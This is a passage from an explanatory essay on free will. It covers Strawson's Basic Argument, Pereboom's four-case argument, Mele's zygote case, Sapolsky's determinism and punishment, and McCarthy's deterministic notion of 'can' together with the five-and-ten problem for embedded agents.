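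Some libertarians, including O'Connor, have appealed instead to the experience of deciding, in which it seems to people that they could choose either option. The common objection that introspection can't reveal the laws of physics is too broad, because someone who feels herself falling can infer that the laws of nature allow people to fall. But she infers this from something that actually happens to her. To find out that her choice was undetermined, Ruth would have to know that she might have made a choice she didn't make, with every particle in her brain in the same place. She doesn't experience the particles, and her deliberation could have felt exactly the same in a deterministic world.

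Van Inwagen grants that there is no good scientific or introspective evidence for free will. He believes in it because he thinks people are plainly responsible for some of what they do, and that they couldn't be without it. He also believes, or at least fervently hopes, that something is wrong with his own replay argument, though he can't say what. An incompatibilist who argues from responsibility to free will is inferring that people's brains are not deterministic from the fact that people deserve blame. It would be strange if we could learn this about brains without examining them. Someone who finds the inference too strange, but still thinks determinism would rule out responsibility, has reason to suspend judgment about whether anyone is responsible for anything.

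## Hard determinism and other denials of free will

Some incompatibilists conclude that nobody has free will. Until the twentieth century most of them were hard determinists, who argue that determinism is true and that it rules out free will. The French philosopher Baron d'Holbach gave this view a classic statement in 1770. He compared a human being to a swimmer in a current, who thinks he is free because he sometimes consents to go with it, although it "always hurries him forward."

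Vihvelin's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses the swimmer to illustrate the mistake of thinking that determinism makes decisions pointless. A hard determinist can avoid this mistake and rely instead on the Consequence Argument or on the claim that free people must be the ultimate source of what they do.

The American lawyer Clarence Darrow appealed to sourcehood in 1924, when he asked a Chicago judge to spare the lives of two teenagers who had admitted murder. "He did not make himself," Darrow said of one of them. Vihvelin points out that this plea doesn't obviously depend on determinism. People make themselves in the everyday way they make gardens and books, using what they already have. But no human being makes anything from scratch, and that would be true even if determinism were false.

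According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), hard determinism has very few defenders, largely because many people think quantum mechanics casts doubt on determinism. Ted Honderich, one of the few, replies that chance among particles may still leave ordinary choices and the brain activity behind them determined. Pereboom (2022), in *Free Will*, takes this possibility seriously. Engineers can ignore quantum chance when they build bridges, and it may largely cancel out in neurons too. Nobody knows whether it does, so most philosophers who now deny free will prefer arguments that work whether or not determinism is true.

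### What each view denies

Pereboom accepts that people choose, deliberate and respond to reasons. He also accepts that they have enough control to be responsible in some senses, such as being open to criticism that might improve them. His view, *hard incompatibilism*, denies that they have the control needed for basic desert.

Pereboom adapts an example from Kant to isolate this kind of desert. A man on a remote island murders everyone else there, and his hatred is so deep that he can't reform. Punishing him wouldn't protect or deter anyone, and there is no society left whose rules could require it. Many people still feel that he deserves to suffer. If he does, the desert is basic, because the example removes every other reason for punishing him.

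| View | What it says people lack | Why they lack it | Could anyone have had it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard determinism | Any free will that determinism would rule out | Determinism is true | Yes, if determinism had been false in the right way |
| Galen Strawson's impossibilism | Ultimate responsibility | It would require people to have made themselves | No |
| Pereboom's hard incompatibilism | The control needed for basic desert | Determinism would remove it, and so would the realistic kinds of chance | Perhaps, if people were agent-causes |

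### The Basic Argument

P. F. Strawson defended resentment as part of ordinary human relationships, but his son Galen thinks nobody could ever deserve it in the deepest sense. *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (Strawson, 1994) describes "true" moral responsibility as the kind that would at least make sense of the idea that eternal torment or bliss could be a just return for what somebody did. Galen Strawson thinks most people believe in this kind of responsibility, which doesn't require believing in hell. His everyday example is someone who is about to spend their last ten-pound note on a cake when they meet a person collecting for Oxfam on the steps of the shop. It seems completely clear to the shopper that what they do next is up to them.

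His *Basic Argument* against such responsibility is a regress. Applied to Ruth's silence at the staff meeting, it runs:

1. Ruth keeps quiet for a reason, and which reasons move her depends on how she is mentally, including what she values and fears.
2. So to be truly responsible for keeping quiet, she must be truly responsible for how she is, at least in the respects that led to her silence.
3. To be truly responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in becoming so.
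4. She could have made that choice only in the light of values and preferences she already had. Call these P1.
5. To be truly responsible for the choice, she must be truly responsible for P1, so she must have chosen P1 too.
6. She could have chosen P1 only in the light of still earlier values, P2, which she must also have chosen, and so on.
7. Nobody can complete an infinite series of such choices. So Ruth is not truly responsible for keeping quiet, and nobody is truly responsible for anything.

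Strawson doesn't deny that people can change. Ruth could take a course in speaking up, but whether she enrolls, and how hard she works at it, will depend on how she already is. Chance wouldn't make her responsible for how she is either, because she wouldn't have chosen any courage she acquired at random.

One way to resist Strawson's argument is to separate Ruth's self from her character. The philosopher C. A. Campbell took this approach in the 1950s, holding that a person's character inclines her one way or another and her self then decides whether to follow that inclination. Strawson replies that unless the self decides by chance, it must also decide as it does because of how it is, so the regress starts again with the self.

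Neil Levy reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the regress, with an argument he calls the *Luck Pincer*. Ruth's timidity is a matter of *constitutive luck*, since she didn't choose the temperament she started with. Her mood that morning, and which considerations happened to occur to her, are matters of *present luck*. Levy argues that every morally significant act depends on at least one of these kinds of luck, and that both undermine responsibility. He thinks Ruth couldn't have undone the effects of luck by working on her timidity over the years, because her efforts would also have depended on her temperament and on what happened to occur to her.

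### Must responsibility go all the way back?

The Basic Argument depends on step 2. Strawson says that almost all his students found the argument convincing and only two had rejected it in fifteen years. Philosophers have been harder to persuade. In *The Bounds of Freedom*, Strawson grants that people can, in a very important sense, be fully responsible for what they do without being responsible for how they are. He thinks compatibilists have described this sense well, but that it isn't the ultimate responsibility people believe they have.

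Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, doubts that ordinary thought supports step 2. Suppose two citizens pass a beggar. One had a good upbringing and stops to help. The other had a bad one and walks on, but would have helped if he had been raised like the first. We ordinarily give more credit to the one who helps, even though he didn't choose his upbringing, and this judgment counts against step 2. But we also tend to think that luck shouldn't affect how much credit a person deserves, which supports the step. Strawson therefore can't defend it just by appealing to common sense.

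Hartman also argues that the requirement is stranger than it looks, because even someone who had always existed and had chosen her values infinitely many times would not meet it. Her responsibility for each choice would derive from her responsibility for an earlier one, and no choice would be the original source. To start the series, she would have to be responsible for how she was before she did what first made her responsible. Hartman doubts that anyone who calls a thief responsible has this in mind.

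Hartman suspects that people start from a sensible principle, that we are responsible only for what is in our control, and slide to an extravagant one, that nothing outside our control can affect what we are responsible for. The second principle can't be right, because Ruth has no control over whether a meteorite destroys the earth before her meeting, yet she could still be to blame for something she does there. Michael Istvan replies on Strawson's behalf that step 2 is more modest than this principle, since it concerns only the parts of Ruth's mind that explain what she did. Hartman accepts this but sees no reason why control over an act should require control over those parts too.

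In place of the regress, Hartman suggests that responsibility emerges gradually. A child who can grasp and act on simple moral reasons is slightly responsible for what she does. Her choices then help shape her character, and over the years she becomes more responsible for both. Hartman agrees with sceptics that the child's first choice came from a nature she didn't choose, but he thinks responsibility can start from conditions for which nobody is responsible.

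The strongest part of his case concerns ordinary excuses. In an example of Susan Wolf's, a dictator raises his son JoJo to admire cruelty, and JoJo grows up to send people to the torture chambers on a whim. Many people are reluctant to blame him fully. A plausible reason is that his upbringing damaged his ability to recognize moral reasons. This explains the reluctance better than the fact that he didn't choose his upbringing, since people who were lucky enough to gain that ability from a good upbringing didn't choose theirs either.

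This explains why we excuse JoJo without excusing everyone, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves to suffer. Strawson describes the responsibility he rejects in terms of hell, which makes it sound purely theological, but Hartman notes that he also describes it as responsibility that could make punishment fair even if the punishment served no practical purpose. Many people think the murderer on the island deserves punishment in this sense. Those who find such punishment unfair because the man didn't choose his hatred already accept something like step 2, and the Basic Argument gives others little reason to change their minds.

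### Professor Plum

Pereboom tries to supply what the Basic Argument lacks. He starts with cases in which nearly everyone would excuse the agent, then removes the unusual features one at a time. In each case, Professor Plum kills Ms. White for selfish reasons. Plum meets the main compatibilist conditions: he acts in character, no irresistible desire moves him, he wants to have the desire he acts on, and he can respond to reasons, including moral ones.

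| Case | What determines Plum's decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists act directly on his brain, using radio-like technology, to make his reasoning selfish |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life so that his reasoning would lead to this decision in these circumstances |
| 3 | His family and community gave him strict training, when he was too young to resist it, with the same result |
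| 4 | He had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world, and nobody manipulated him |

The argument is then:

1. In Case 1, Plum doesn't deserve blame in the basic sense.
2. No difference between Case 1 and Case 2 is relevant to what he deserves, and the same is true of Cases 2 and 3 and of Cases 3 and 4.
3. So he doesn't deserve blame in Case 4 either.
4. The best explanation for all four verdicts is that causes beyond his control determined his decision. So nobody in a deterministic world deserves blame in the basic sense.

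In Pereboom's 2001 version of Case 1, the scientists produce Plum's "every state from moment to moment". Demetriou (2012), in *Free Will Fundamentals*, argues that this manipulation suppresses Plum's agency. (She is the Kristin Mickelson who criticized Vihvelin's definitions.) If the scientists directly cause each of his thoughts, it is hard to see how one thought leads him to the next. He would be like a film of someone reasoning, in which no frame causes the one after it. A compatibilist can therefore excuse him without appealing to determinism. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) defends the related view that Plum's act isn't really an exercise of his own agency, because another agent intervenes in the process leading to it.

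Matheson (2015) argues in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* that Pereboom significantly and unnecessarily weakened his argument in response to Demetriou. In Pereboom's 2014 version, the scientists press a button just before Plum starts thinking. This makes him more selfish than he would otherwise be, and he does the rest of the reasoning himself. The change protects Plum's agency but makes it less obvious that he isn't responsible. Hunger or bad news can make people more selfish too, and we don't usually excuse murder on those grounds.

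### The goddess and the zygote

Alfred Mele's example avoids this problem, because nobody interferes with the agent after conception:

1. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of the universe and its deterministic laws.
2. She works out that if she places a zygote (a fertilized egg) of a particular kind in a woman called Mary, it will grow into a man who will bring about that event.
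3. She creates the zygote, places it in Mary and does nothing more.
4. The man, Ernie, grows up rational and self-controlled, and meets every condition that compatibilists have proposed. Thirty years later he thinks carefully, judges that a certain act is best and performs it, which causes the event Diana wanted.
5. Ernie doesn't seem morally responsible for the act, because Diana made him so that he would perform it.
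6. Bert is an exact duplicate of Ernie whom nobody designed. He performs the same act for the same reasons, also in a deterministic world. Nothing about him makes him more responsible than Ernie.
7. So Bert isn't responsible, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world.

### Accept the verdict or find a difference

Michael McKenna uses the term *hard-line* for the reply that the manipulated agent is responsible after all. This reply is quite plausible for Ernie. According to step 6, his origin makes no difference to his responsibility. Vihvelin asks why, in that case, the argument should not start with Bert. He is sane, thoughtful and well informed, and by ordinary standards he is responsible for what he does. If Diana's role is irrelevant, Ernie must be responsible too.

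Defenders of Mele's argument can say that the verdict about Ernie is the firmer of the two. But our reaction to him may come from imagining a goddess with a plan, which step 6 requires us to ignore. They can also say that Ernie isn't responsible because the causes of his act go back to things beyond his control, but as Vihvelin observes, the argument was supposed to prove that.

A hard-line reply is less appealing in Plum's case because many people find it very hard to believe that he deserves blame for a murder scientists programmed him to commit. Compatibilists may prefer a *soft-line* reply, which excuses the manipulated agent but identifies a relevant difference between him and ordinary people.

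Personal history is one candidate. Fischer and Ravizza require a person to have come to own the mechanism behind her action in an appropriate way. This requirement would excuse a kind man whom scientists turned into a killer overnight. It does little to excuse Ernie, who, like Bert, had thirty years to form his own view of himself. A critic can also adjust an example to meet whatever historical condition the compatibilist proposes.

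A soft-line reply might also appeal to the manipulator's intention. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, points out that anyone who makes a soft-line reply needs a plausible condition on responsibility that the manipulated agent fails to meet. A condition that only rules out intentional manipulation looks ad hoc. He asks us to replace the scientists in the early cases with a machine that formed by accident and has the same effects. If Plum is still not to blame, the scientists' intention isn't what excused him in the original cases.

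This works well against a compatibilist who relies on intentions in Case 1. It works less well for designed agents, because if chance, rather than Diana, had assembled Ernie's zygote, he would simply be Bert, and whether Bert is responsible is the point in dispute.

A compatibilist can combine the two replies, excusing Plum in the original Case 1 because the scientists took over his thinking, and holding Ernie responsible because Diana left his thinking intact. Plum's responsibility in Case 2 then depends on what the programming did. He is like Ernie if it left him able to see why murder is wrong and to act on that, and more like JoJo if it didn't.

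### What a designer adds

Ernie and Bert are the same from conception onwards, but Diana's plan affects what would have happened in other circumstances. The pseudo-random generator described earlier shows how. It multiplied by 5, added 3 and kept the remainder after dividing by 16, and a programmer who wanted the third number to be 8 chose a seed of 7. If the rule had been to add 1 instead of 3, she would have worked backwards again and entered 13, which gives 2, 11, 8, so the third number would still have been 8. If the seed had come from a clock that happened to read 7, the new rule would have given 4, 5, 10.

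Design therefore makes an outcome more secure than determinism alone does. If Mary had lived in a colder country or eaten a different diet, Diana would have designed a different zygote and still brought about the event she wanted, whereas Bert might never have performed the act. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias use this kind of difference in a soft-line reply, arguing roughly that the source of an act is whatever it depends on most reliably across changes in circumstances. The source of Ernie's act is then Diana's plan, while the source of Bert's is his own deliberation. Other philosophers have disputed their account of causes.

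Diana's plan affects how we should treat her. If the act is a murder, she is a murderer too, and anyone who wants to prevent another murder should start with her. Ernie could also complain that she used him, while Bert has nobody to complain about. But two people who plan a robbery together can both be fully to blame, so Diana's guilt doesn't automatically reduce Ernie's. It would also be odd if Ernie could find out whether he deserves blame only by investigating what a goddess intended before he existed.

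People who feel that Ernie is unfree may be responding partly to the way Diana used him. If so, they shouldn't transfer that reaction to Bert, because determinism alone doesn't imply that anyone used him. *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect* gives another reason for caution, reporting that people judge responsibility differently when one person is manipulated than when everyone is determined. In Pereboom's early cases only Plum is manipulated, but in Case 4 everyone is determined. The findings also challenge compatibilist replies to Pereboom, so they don't settle who is right.

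### Sapolsky's *Determined*

The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky brought the denial of free will to a large audience with his 2023 book *Determined*. He calls his position hard incompatibilism, but he is a hard determinist in the usual philosophical sense, because he argues that the world is deterministic and that free will is therefore an illusion. He traces an act back from the brain activity a moment before it to the person's hormones that day, their adolescence, childhood and time in the womb, and finally their genes and culture. He challenges defenders of free will to show a neuron whose activity was independent of these influences.

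Sapolsky gives the example of a man collecting garbage at a college graduation. He says that if the man and one of the graduates had swapped genes, families and everything else that shaped them, they would also have swapped places.

Fischer, in a review of the book, and Adam Piovarchy, in *The Conversation*, both objected to how Sapolsky sets up the problem. Compatibilists say that free people need abilities such as responding to reasons, not uncaused neurons, and a complete causal history of these abilities doesn't show that nobody has them. To get from facts about hormones to his conclusion, Sapolsky needs an argument that such a history rules out responsibility, like the ones Strawson and Pereboom offer.

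He does better against Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist who argued that luck averages out in the long run. Sapolsky replies that bad luck tends to compound. Growing up in poverty, for example, may cause stress that affects a child's developing brain and leaves the child less able to use later opportunities. The two debated free will publicly before Dennett died in April 2024. They disagreed partly because they had different kinds of desert in mind. As Pereboom explains, Dennett thought wrongdoers can deserve punishment, but that the whole practice of giving people what they deserve is justified by its good consequences. That isn't basic desert, so a sceptic can reject basic desert and still agree with much of what Dennett said.

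Sapolsky has also debated the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, whose *Free Agents* came out in the same month as *Determined*. Mitchell rejects determinism itself. He argues that an organism's physical details leave its future partly open, and that the organism can settle what happens for its own reasons.

### What sceptics keep and what they give up

A person can reject basic desert and still think about what to do. *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* reports that Pereboom has an account of how someone can deliberate rationally while believing that earlier causes determine her actions. Sceptics can also judge that an act was wrong and that it reflected badly on the person who did it. Bruce Waller adds that people can *take* responsibility for their lives without deserving blame if things go badly, much as someone can take charge of organizing a conference.

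Pereboom also keeps much of everyday criticism. Suppose a colleague lies about Ruth to get her job. Ruth can ask him why he did it and whether he thinks it was right, and if his answer is poor, she can ask for an apology. Caruso and Pereboom (2022), in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, justify such exchanges by their aims of protecting people, repairing relationships and helping wrongdoers improve. On this view, Ruth does have to give up the thought that he deserves to suffer for what he did, along with any resentment that depends on it.

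Denying free will has its largest effect on criminal punishment. Retributive punishment aims to give offenders the suffering they deserve, so sceptics reject it. Strawson says that punishing people for their actions is ultimately no more just than punishing them for the color of their hair. He admits that punishment may be indispensable in practice.

Pereboom compares dangerous criminals to carriers of a dangerous infection. A carrier may have done nothing wrong, but the state can confine her to protect others. It must treat her no more harshly than safety requires and release her when the danger is over, and it should try to cure her. Pereboom thinks the same reasoning allows the state to detain violent offenders and obliges it to rehabilitate them. Gregg Caruso extends the comparison to public health, which tries to prevent disease as well as contain it. He would put much more effort into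 addressing the causes of crime, such as poverty and abuse.

Critics worry that this would allow the state to lock up people who have done nothing, since a carrier can be dangerous before she infects anyone. A retributivist can object that innocent people don't deserve to be detained. Sceptics need other reasons, such as the value of liberty and the unreliability of predictions about who will turn violent. These are good reasons at present, but they would weaken if the predictions became accurate. The comparison with quarantine also gives little reason to detain a man who has murdered the one person he hated and is no danger to anyone else.

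Saul Smilansky objects that if offenders don't deserve hardship, the state owes them compensation for confining them, and prisons would have to become so pleasant that they no longer deterred anyone. He calls such confinement "funishment". The objection seems exaggerated, because few would say that people in quarantine are owed a luxury hotel, though they are entitled to decent conditions and good care.

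Some sceptics make a more cautious case against retribution. They argue that deliberately harming someone requires a strong justification, and that courts already require proof beyond reasonable doubt before they punish. If it is seriously doubtful that anyone deserves to suffer, a state that makes people suffer *because they deserve it* does not meet that standard. A reader who finds both the Basic Argument and the replies to it inconclusive can accept this reasoning and still support detention and fines that protect people.

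## How a deterministic agent can consider its own options

Planning usually means comparing alternatives. At her staff meeting, Ruth thinks about what would happen if she spoke and what would happen if she kept quiet, though she will do only one. If she believes in determinism, she believes the past and the laws of nature already settle which. Similarly, a chess program scores dozens of moves, though its code and the position on the board allow it to make only one.

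In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientists McCarthy and Hayes (1969) treated this as an engineering problem. They wanted a program that decides what to do by proving that a course of action will achieve its goal. Such a program has to show that it has alternatives "without denying that it is a deterministic machine", so it needs an exact meaning for "can".

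### Cutting the wire

McCarthy and Hayes describe the world as a system of *automata*, simple machines that send each other signals. An automaton's next state depends only on its present state and the signals it receives, so the system is deterministic. To find out what one automaton can do:

1. Disconnect the wires that carry its output.
2. Feed signals of your own choosing into the loose ends.
3. Let the rest of the system run by its usual rules.
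4. If some sequence of signals would eventually produce a certain result, the automaton *can* produce that result.

A simplified version of their example has two automata, a sender and a counter. The sender sends a 2 at the first tick and a 1 at every later tick. The counter starts at 0 and adds each number it receives. The wire between them can carry only 1s and 2s.

| | Start | After tick 1 | After tick 2 | After tick 3 |
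|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire intact, sender sends 2, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Wire cut, someone feeds in 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With the wire intact, the counter never shows 1. It would if the first signal were a 1, so the sender can make it show 1 but won't. The sender can't make the counter go down, because no sequence of 1s and 2s does that. In the original example, a third automaton also feeds the counter, but it can't make the counter show 1, because the sender's first signal, a 2, takes the count past 1 whatever the third automaton does.

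McCarthy (2000) credits a four-year-old, Sarah McCarthy, with the best summary of the sender's position: "I can, but I won't."

An incompatibilist will correctly object that the sender's own rule requires a 2 at the first tick, so feeding in a 1 breaks the system's rules, much as Lewis's small miracle breaks a law of nature. The definition therefore doesn't refute the Consequence Argument. But McCarthy and Hayes wanted a sense of "can" for making decisions. A program that decides by reasoning hasn't yet worked out what it will do, and it needs to know what would follow from each possible output.

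The definition replaces everything inside the automaton, so what an automaton can do depends on its position in the system and not on its internal workings. This gives strange answers about people, which vary with where we draw the automaton's boundary. If we draw it at the joints, a man can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we draw it where nerve signals reach the muscles, he can't do that, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned. McCarthy and Hayes also imagine drawing it further in, at an "organ of will" that sends decisions to the rest of the brain. In that case he can't dial the President's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it.

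A cut at the nerves would also imply that Danielle, who is incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog, can pick up the blond puppy. The conditional analysis made the same mistake. McCarthy and Hayes would probably not mind, because they don't think there is a single best notion of "can". If we kept moving the cut inwards, we would end up with a notion of "can" that lets a person do only what he actually does, which would be useless for planning.

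The answers also depend on how we divide the world into automata. A Martian might group everyone's heads into one automaton and everyone's bodies into another. McCarthy and Hayes reply that a person's head interacts much more with her own body than with other heads, and that a system can rarely be divided in two quite different ways that both leave so few signals between the parts. This is a good reason to treat Ruth as a unit, but it doesn't determine how to divide her into parts.

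### McCarthy's simple free will

McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, later proposed a two-stage theory of choice. The agent first works out which actions are available and what each would lead to. It then takes the action whose result it prefers.

The first stage uses a function, Result(a, s), which gives the situation that would follow if the agent did action a in situation s. It covers every available action and doesn't specify which one will happen, so the future branches. The second stage adds a rule:

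Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the agent prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ otherwise.

In McCarthy's example, "greedy John" can choose between an action that would leave him with $2 million and one that would leave him with $1 million. He prefers more money, so the formulas entail that he takes the first. The two options are branches in the theory John uses to decide, and what he does is fully determined. List thinks agential possibilities are really open, whereas McCarthy's account needs only a model that branches.

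Whether a system has this kind of free will depends on its structure as well as its behavior. A tic-tac-toe program that compares moves has it, but one that looks up each position in a table doesn't, even if both make the same moves. McCarthy doubted that frogs compare the results of catching different flies, and he suggested a test for apes in which an ape pulls a lever to drop a prize through six baffles. The baffles have 64 settings and can send the prize to the ape or to a rival. If the ape practiced on 32 settings and then handled the other 32 without trial and error, it would probably be predicting where the prize would go.

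McCarthy calls the theory simple because it omits knowing that one has choices and wanting more of them, or fewer, as when someone burns her bridges. It also leaves out praise and blame, and games in which the best strategy is to choose at random. He says more about knowledge of one's choices in his 2000 paper. A typical chess program scores its moves one by one, while a human player can also consider the whole set and notice that her position is cramped.

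The theory also assumes the Result function is given. An agent that has to work out the results itself, by reasoning about a world that includes the agent, can make serious mistakes.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. The agent knows its own code. It also knows the code of its tiny universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It follows this procedure:

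1. Spend a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y".
2. If one turns up in which x is greater than y, take the five.
3. Otherwise, take the ten.

If the agent searches for long enough, it takes the five, partly because of how formal logic treats the word "if". In formal logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So if the agent doesn't take the ten, "if I take the ten, I get nothing" and "if I take the ten, I get a million dollars" are both true.

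The other ingredient is Löb's theorem. It says that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0". Then:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent will find a proof of P and, because 5 is more than 0, take the five.
3. The universe then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the ten, so the second half of P is true as well.
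5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this, because it knows both programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove P.
7. It finds the proof and takes the five.

The agent makes no logical mistake. Everything it proves is true, including P, which is true because the agent acts on it. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*, and thinking for longer doesn't help. Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent loosely based on updateless decision theory (UDT). The agent checks a proof supplied from outside and acts on it if it is valid, so a malicious helper can exploit the agent by supplying a valid proof that the worse action is best.

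Using probabilities instead of proofs leads to a different problem. To work out what taking the ten is worth, the agent needs the probability of each payoff B given the action A:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If it is certain that it won't take the ten, this comes to 0/0, which has no value.

### Repairs

Cutting the wire gives the right answer, because if we disconnect the agent's output and feed in "ten", the universe pays 10. A forum post, *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, proposes something similar, in which the agent considers copies of itself that take a given action when they reach the decision. Demski and Garrabrant worry about such solutions in general, because anyone who can put a different agent into the problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, "which is most of the work", whereas an agent inside the world has to find that boundary itself.

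Alternatively, the agent could look for short proofs first. In this simple universe it would then take the ten, because the genuine proofs are very short. But if the universe's code were more complicated, the genuine proofs would get longer and the spurious one would not.

Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces the problem to comparing actions. An agent that wants only to get at least $7 can look for an action that provably achieves this and then take it. Its proof assumes that it takes the action, and this assumption is true because it does. This agent avoids the problem, but someone has to choose the $7 threshold. An agent that takes the $10 by default, and switches only if it proves that the $5 is better, still has the original problem.

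Some repairs stop the agent from being sure what it will do. Under the *chicken rule*, an agent that proves it won't take some action immediately takes it. Like the device with two lights described earlier, it defies predictions of its own behavior, so it can't use a proof that it won't take the ten to show that the ten is worthless. Agents that learn can instead use *epsilon-exploration*, occasionally taking each action at moments they can't predict. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains why learning agents need something like this. The paper's agents get their probabilities from a kind of betting market, and a trader who bets that an action would be disastrous loses no money if the agent never takes it.

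Uncertainty alone isn't enough. Suppose an agent always takes the left path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, because it would be malfunctioning, so it keeps going left. Exploration would correct this, but it teaches the agent what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. A single random theft might go unpunished, but if it were the kind of agent that steals, the interviewer wouldn't hire it.

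The harder cases involve other agents that resemble the one deciding. In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. If we cut only one agent's wire, the other's choice stays the same and refusing looks best. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else and treat their choices as evidence about what similar agents will do, so they can cooperate with their twins. But they reason with conditional probabilities, which works only for actions they give some chance of taking.

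*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem, but it doesn't apply them to the choice between the bills. There is still no general account of what would follow from an action that an agent can prove it won't take. Demski and Garrabrant think the example shows that we don't understand something people do easily, though they don't expect future machines to fail at this choice. A person who knows she will take the ten may think she would have to be blind to take the five, but she still takes the ten.

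### Does deliberation require open options?

Philosophers have asked whether a person who believes in determinism can deliberate *rationally*, without contradicting herself. Van Inwagen and others think she can't. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, discusses their argument, which is roughly this:

1. Someone who is deliberating about whether to do A or B believes that she can do A and that she can do B.
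2. If determinism is true, she can do only one of them.
3. So a determinist who deliberates, and who understands what determinism implies, has inconsistent beliefs.

Van Inwagen concluded that anyone who rejects free will holds a theory that he "contradicts with every deliberate word and act".

*Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* (Kapitan 1986) gives "can" a weaker meaning in the first step. A hiker stops at a fork in the path. When a companion asks whether anything will cause him to take one branch, he says that as far as he can tell it is entirely up to him. Kapitan thinks the hiker treats a branch as open if he assumes that he would take it if and only if he chose to, and that nothing he believes settles whether he will.

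A determinist can assume that both of her options are open. She believes that *whatever* she does will be determined, but she doesn't believe of either option that it is the determined one. Kapitan suspects that his opponents confuse not believing that an act is determined with believing that it isn't.

Both assumptions are necessary. Nadia believes that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to. But she dislikes it and fears it will give her a rash, and she believes that this dislike and fear will cause her not to choose it. Chocolate is therefore no longer an option for her to deliberate about.

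In van Inwagen's best example, a man is in a room with two doors and knows that one is locked, but not which. He is uncertain which door he will leave by, but he can't sensibly deliberate about that. He can only deliberate about which door to try. Van Inwagen thinks a determinist is always in this position, because all but one of her options are closed and she doesn't know which one is open.

Caruso answers with a condition he takes from Pereboom. To deliberate rationally between two actions, a person must believe that if she judged either one best, she would normally do it on that basis. The man in the room doesn't believe this, because he might decide on the locked door. Ruth can believe it about both speaking and keeping quiet, even if she is a determinist. *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) objects that Pereboom hasn't explained how the determinist's ordinary situation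 differs from cases where deliberation is irrational. But they do seem to differ, because the door would stay locked whatever the man decided, while Ruth's silence is settled partly through her decision to keep quiet.

In a harder case from Yishai Cohen, Betty can press one button to get $1,000 or another to send the money to Oxfam. She believes that neuroscientists have tossed a coin to select a button and will make her slightly more or less selfish so that she presses it. Cohen argues that she can't rationally deliberate, any more than someone watching billiards on television can deliberate about which ball goes in. Caruso replies that the viewer contributes nothing to the shot, but whatever Betty does will come about through her own decision.

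That answers the comparison with billiards, but another detail of the case may help Caruso more. Cohen stipulates that the scientists don't alter Betty's final judgment about what she has most reason to do, so she might judge that Oxfam should get the money and still press the other button. It is then hard to see how she can believe that her action would follow her judgment, so the case may not meet Pereboom's condition after all.

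### What planning needs, and what blame needs

The agent that always goes left is uncertain about what it will do, but it doesn't believe it would go right if it judged that best, because it thinks only a malfunction could make it do so. Its reasoning therefore fails Pereboom's condition, and uncertainty alone doesn't fix that flaw. But the philosophers' conditions cover only when someone can treat an option as open. They don't cover how to work out what the option would lead to, which is the difficult part for a program.

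To plan, an agent needs a model in which its output can vary while the things that don't depend on that output stay fixed. The agent must also not have already decided what to do, and its output must depend on how it assesses the options. None of this requires the past and the laws of nature to leave more than one action open. Incompatibilists can accept that and still deny that such an agent is able to do otherwise, because having a useful model of an option doesn't establish the ability to take it.

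Having options in this sense isn't enough for responsibility. A chess program compares moves and picks the best, but nobody thinks it deserves blame for them. A person can also be to blame without comparing options. McCarthy points out that practice replaces deliberate choice with automatic reactions, but a driver who runs someone over out of careless habit can still be at fault.

The *capacity* to compare options matters more. An old legal test for insanity was whether the accused was unable to understand the nature and consequences of his acts, and McCarthy notes that this is essentially his own test for free will. Someone who can't foresee what his alternatives would lead to has a good excuse on most theories of responsibility. It is a further question whether people who can foresee this deserve blame in the basic sense. Cohen thinks that deliberation and responsibility require the same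 kind of control, so either both are compatible with determinism or neither is. Caruso argues that determinists can deliberate perfectly well, but he doesn't believe that anyone deserves blame in the basic sense.

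## What a theory of agency for advanced AI needs

To plan, a program needs only a useful model of its options. Some philosophers think AI systems could also have free will, and one thinks some systems already do. Others think current systems lack the kind of agency free will requires. Determinism plays only a small part in this disagreement.

### List's three conditions

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List judges AI systems by the conditions he uses for people:

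- Intentional agency: the system pursues goals on the basis of states that work as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: more than one course of action is open to it.
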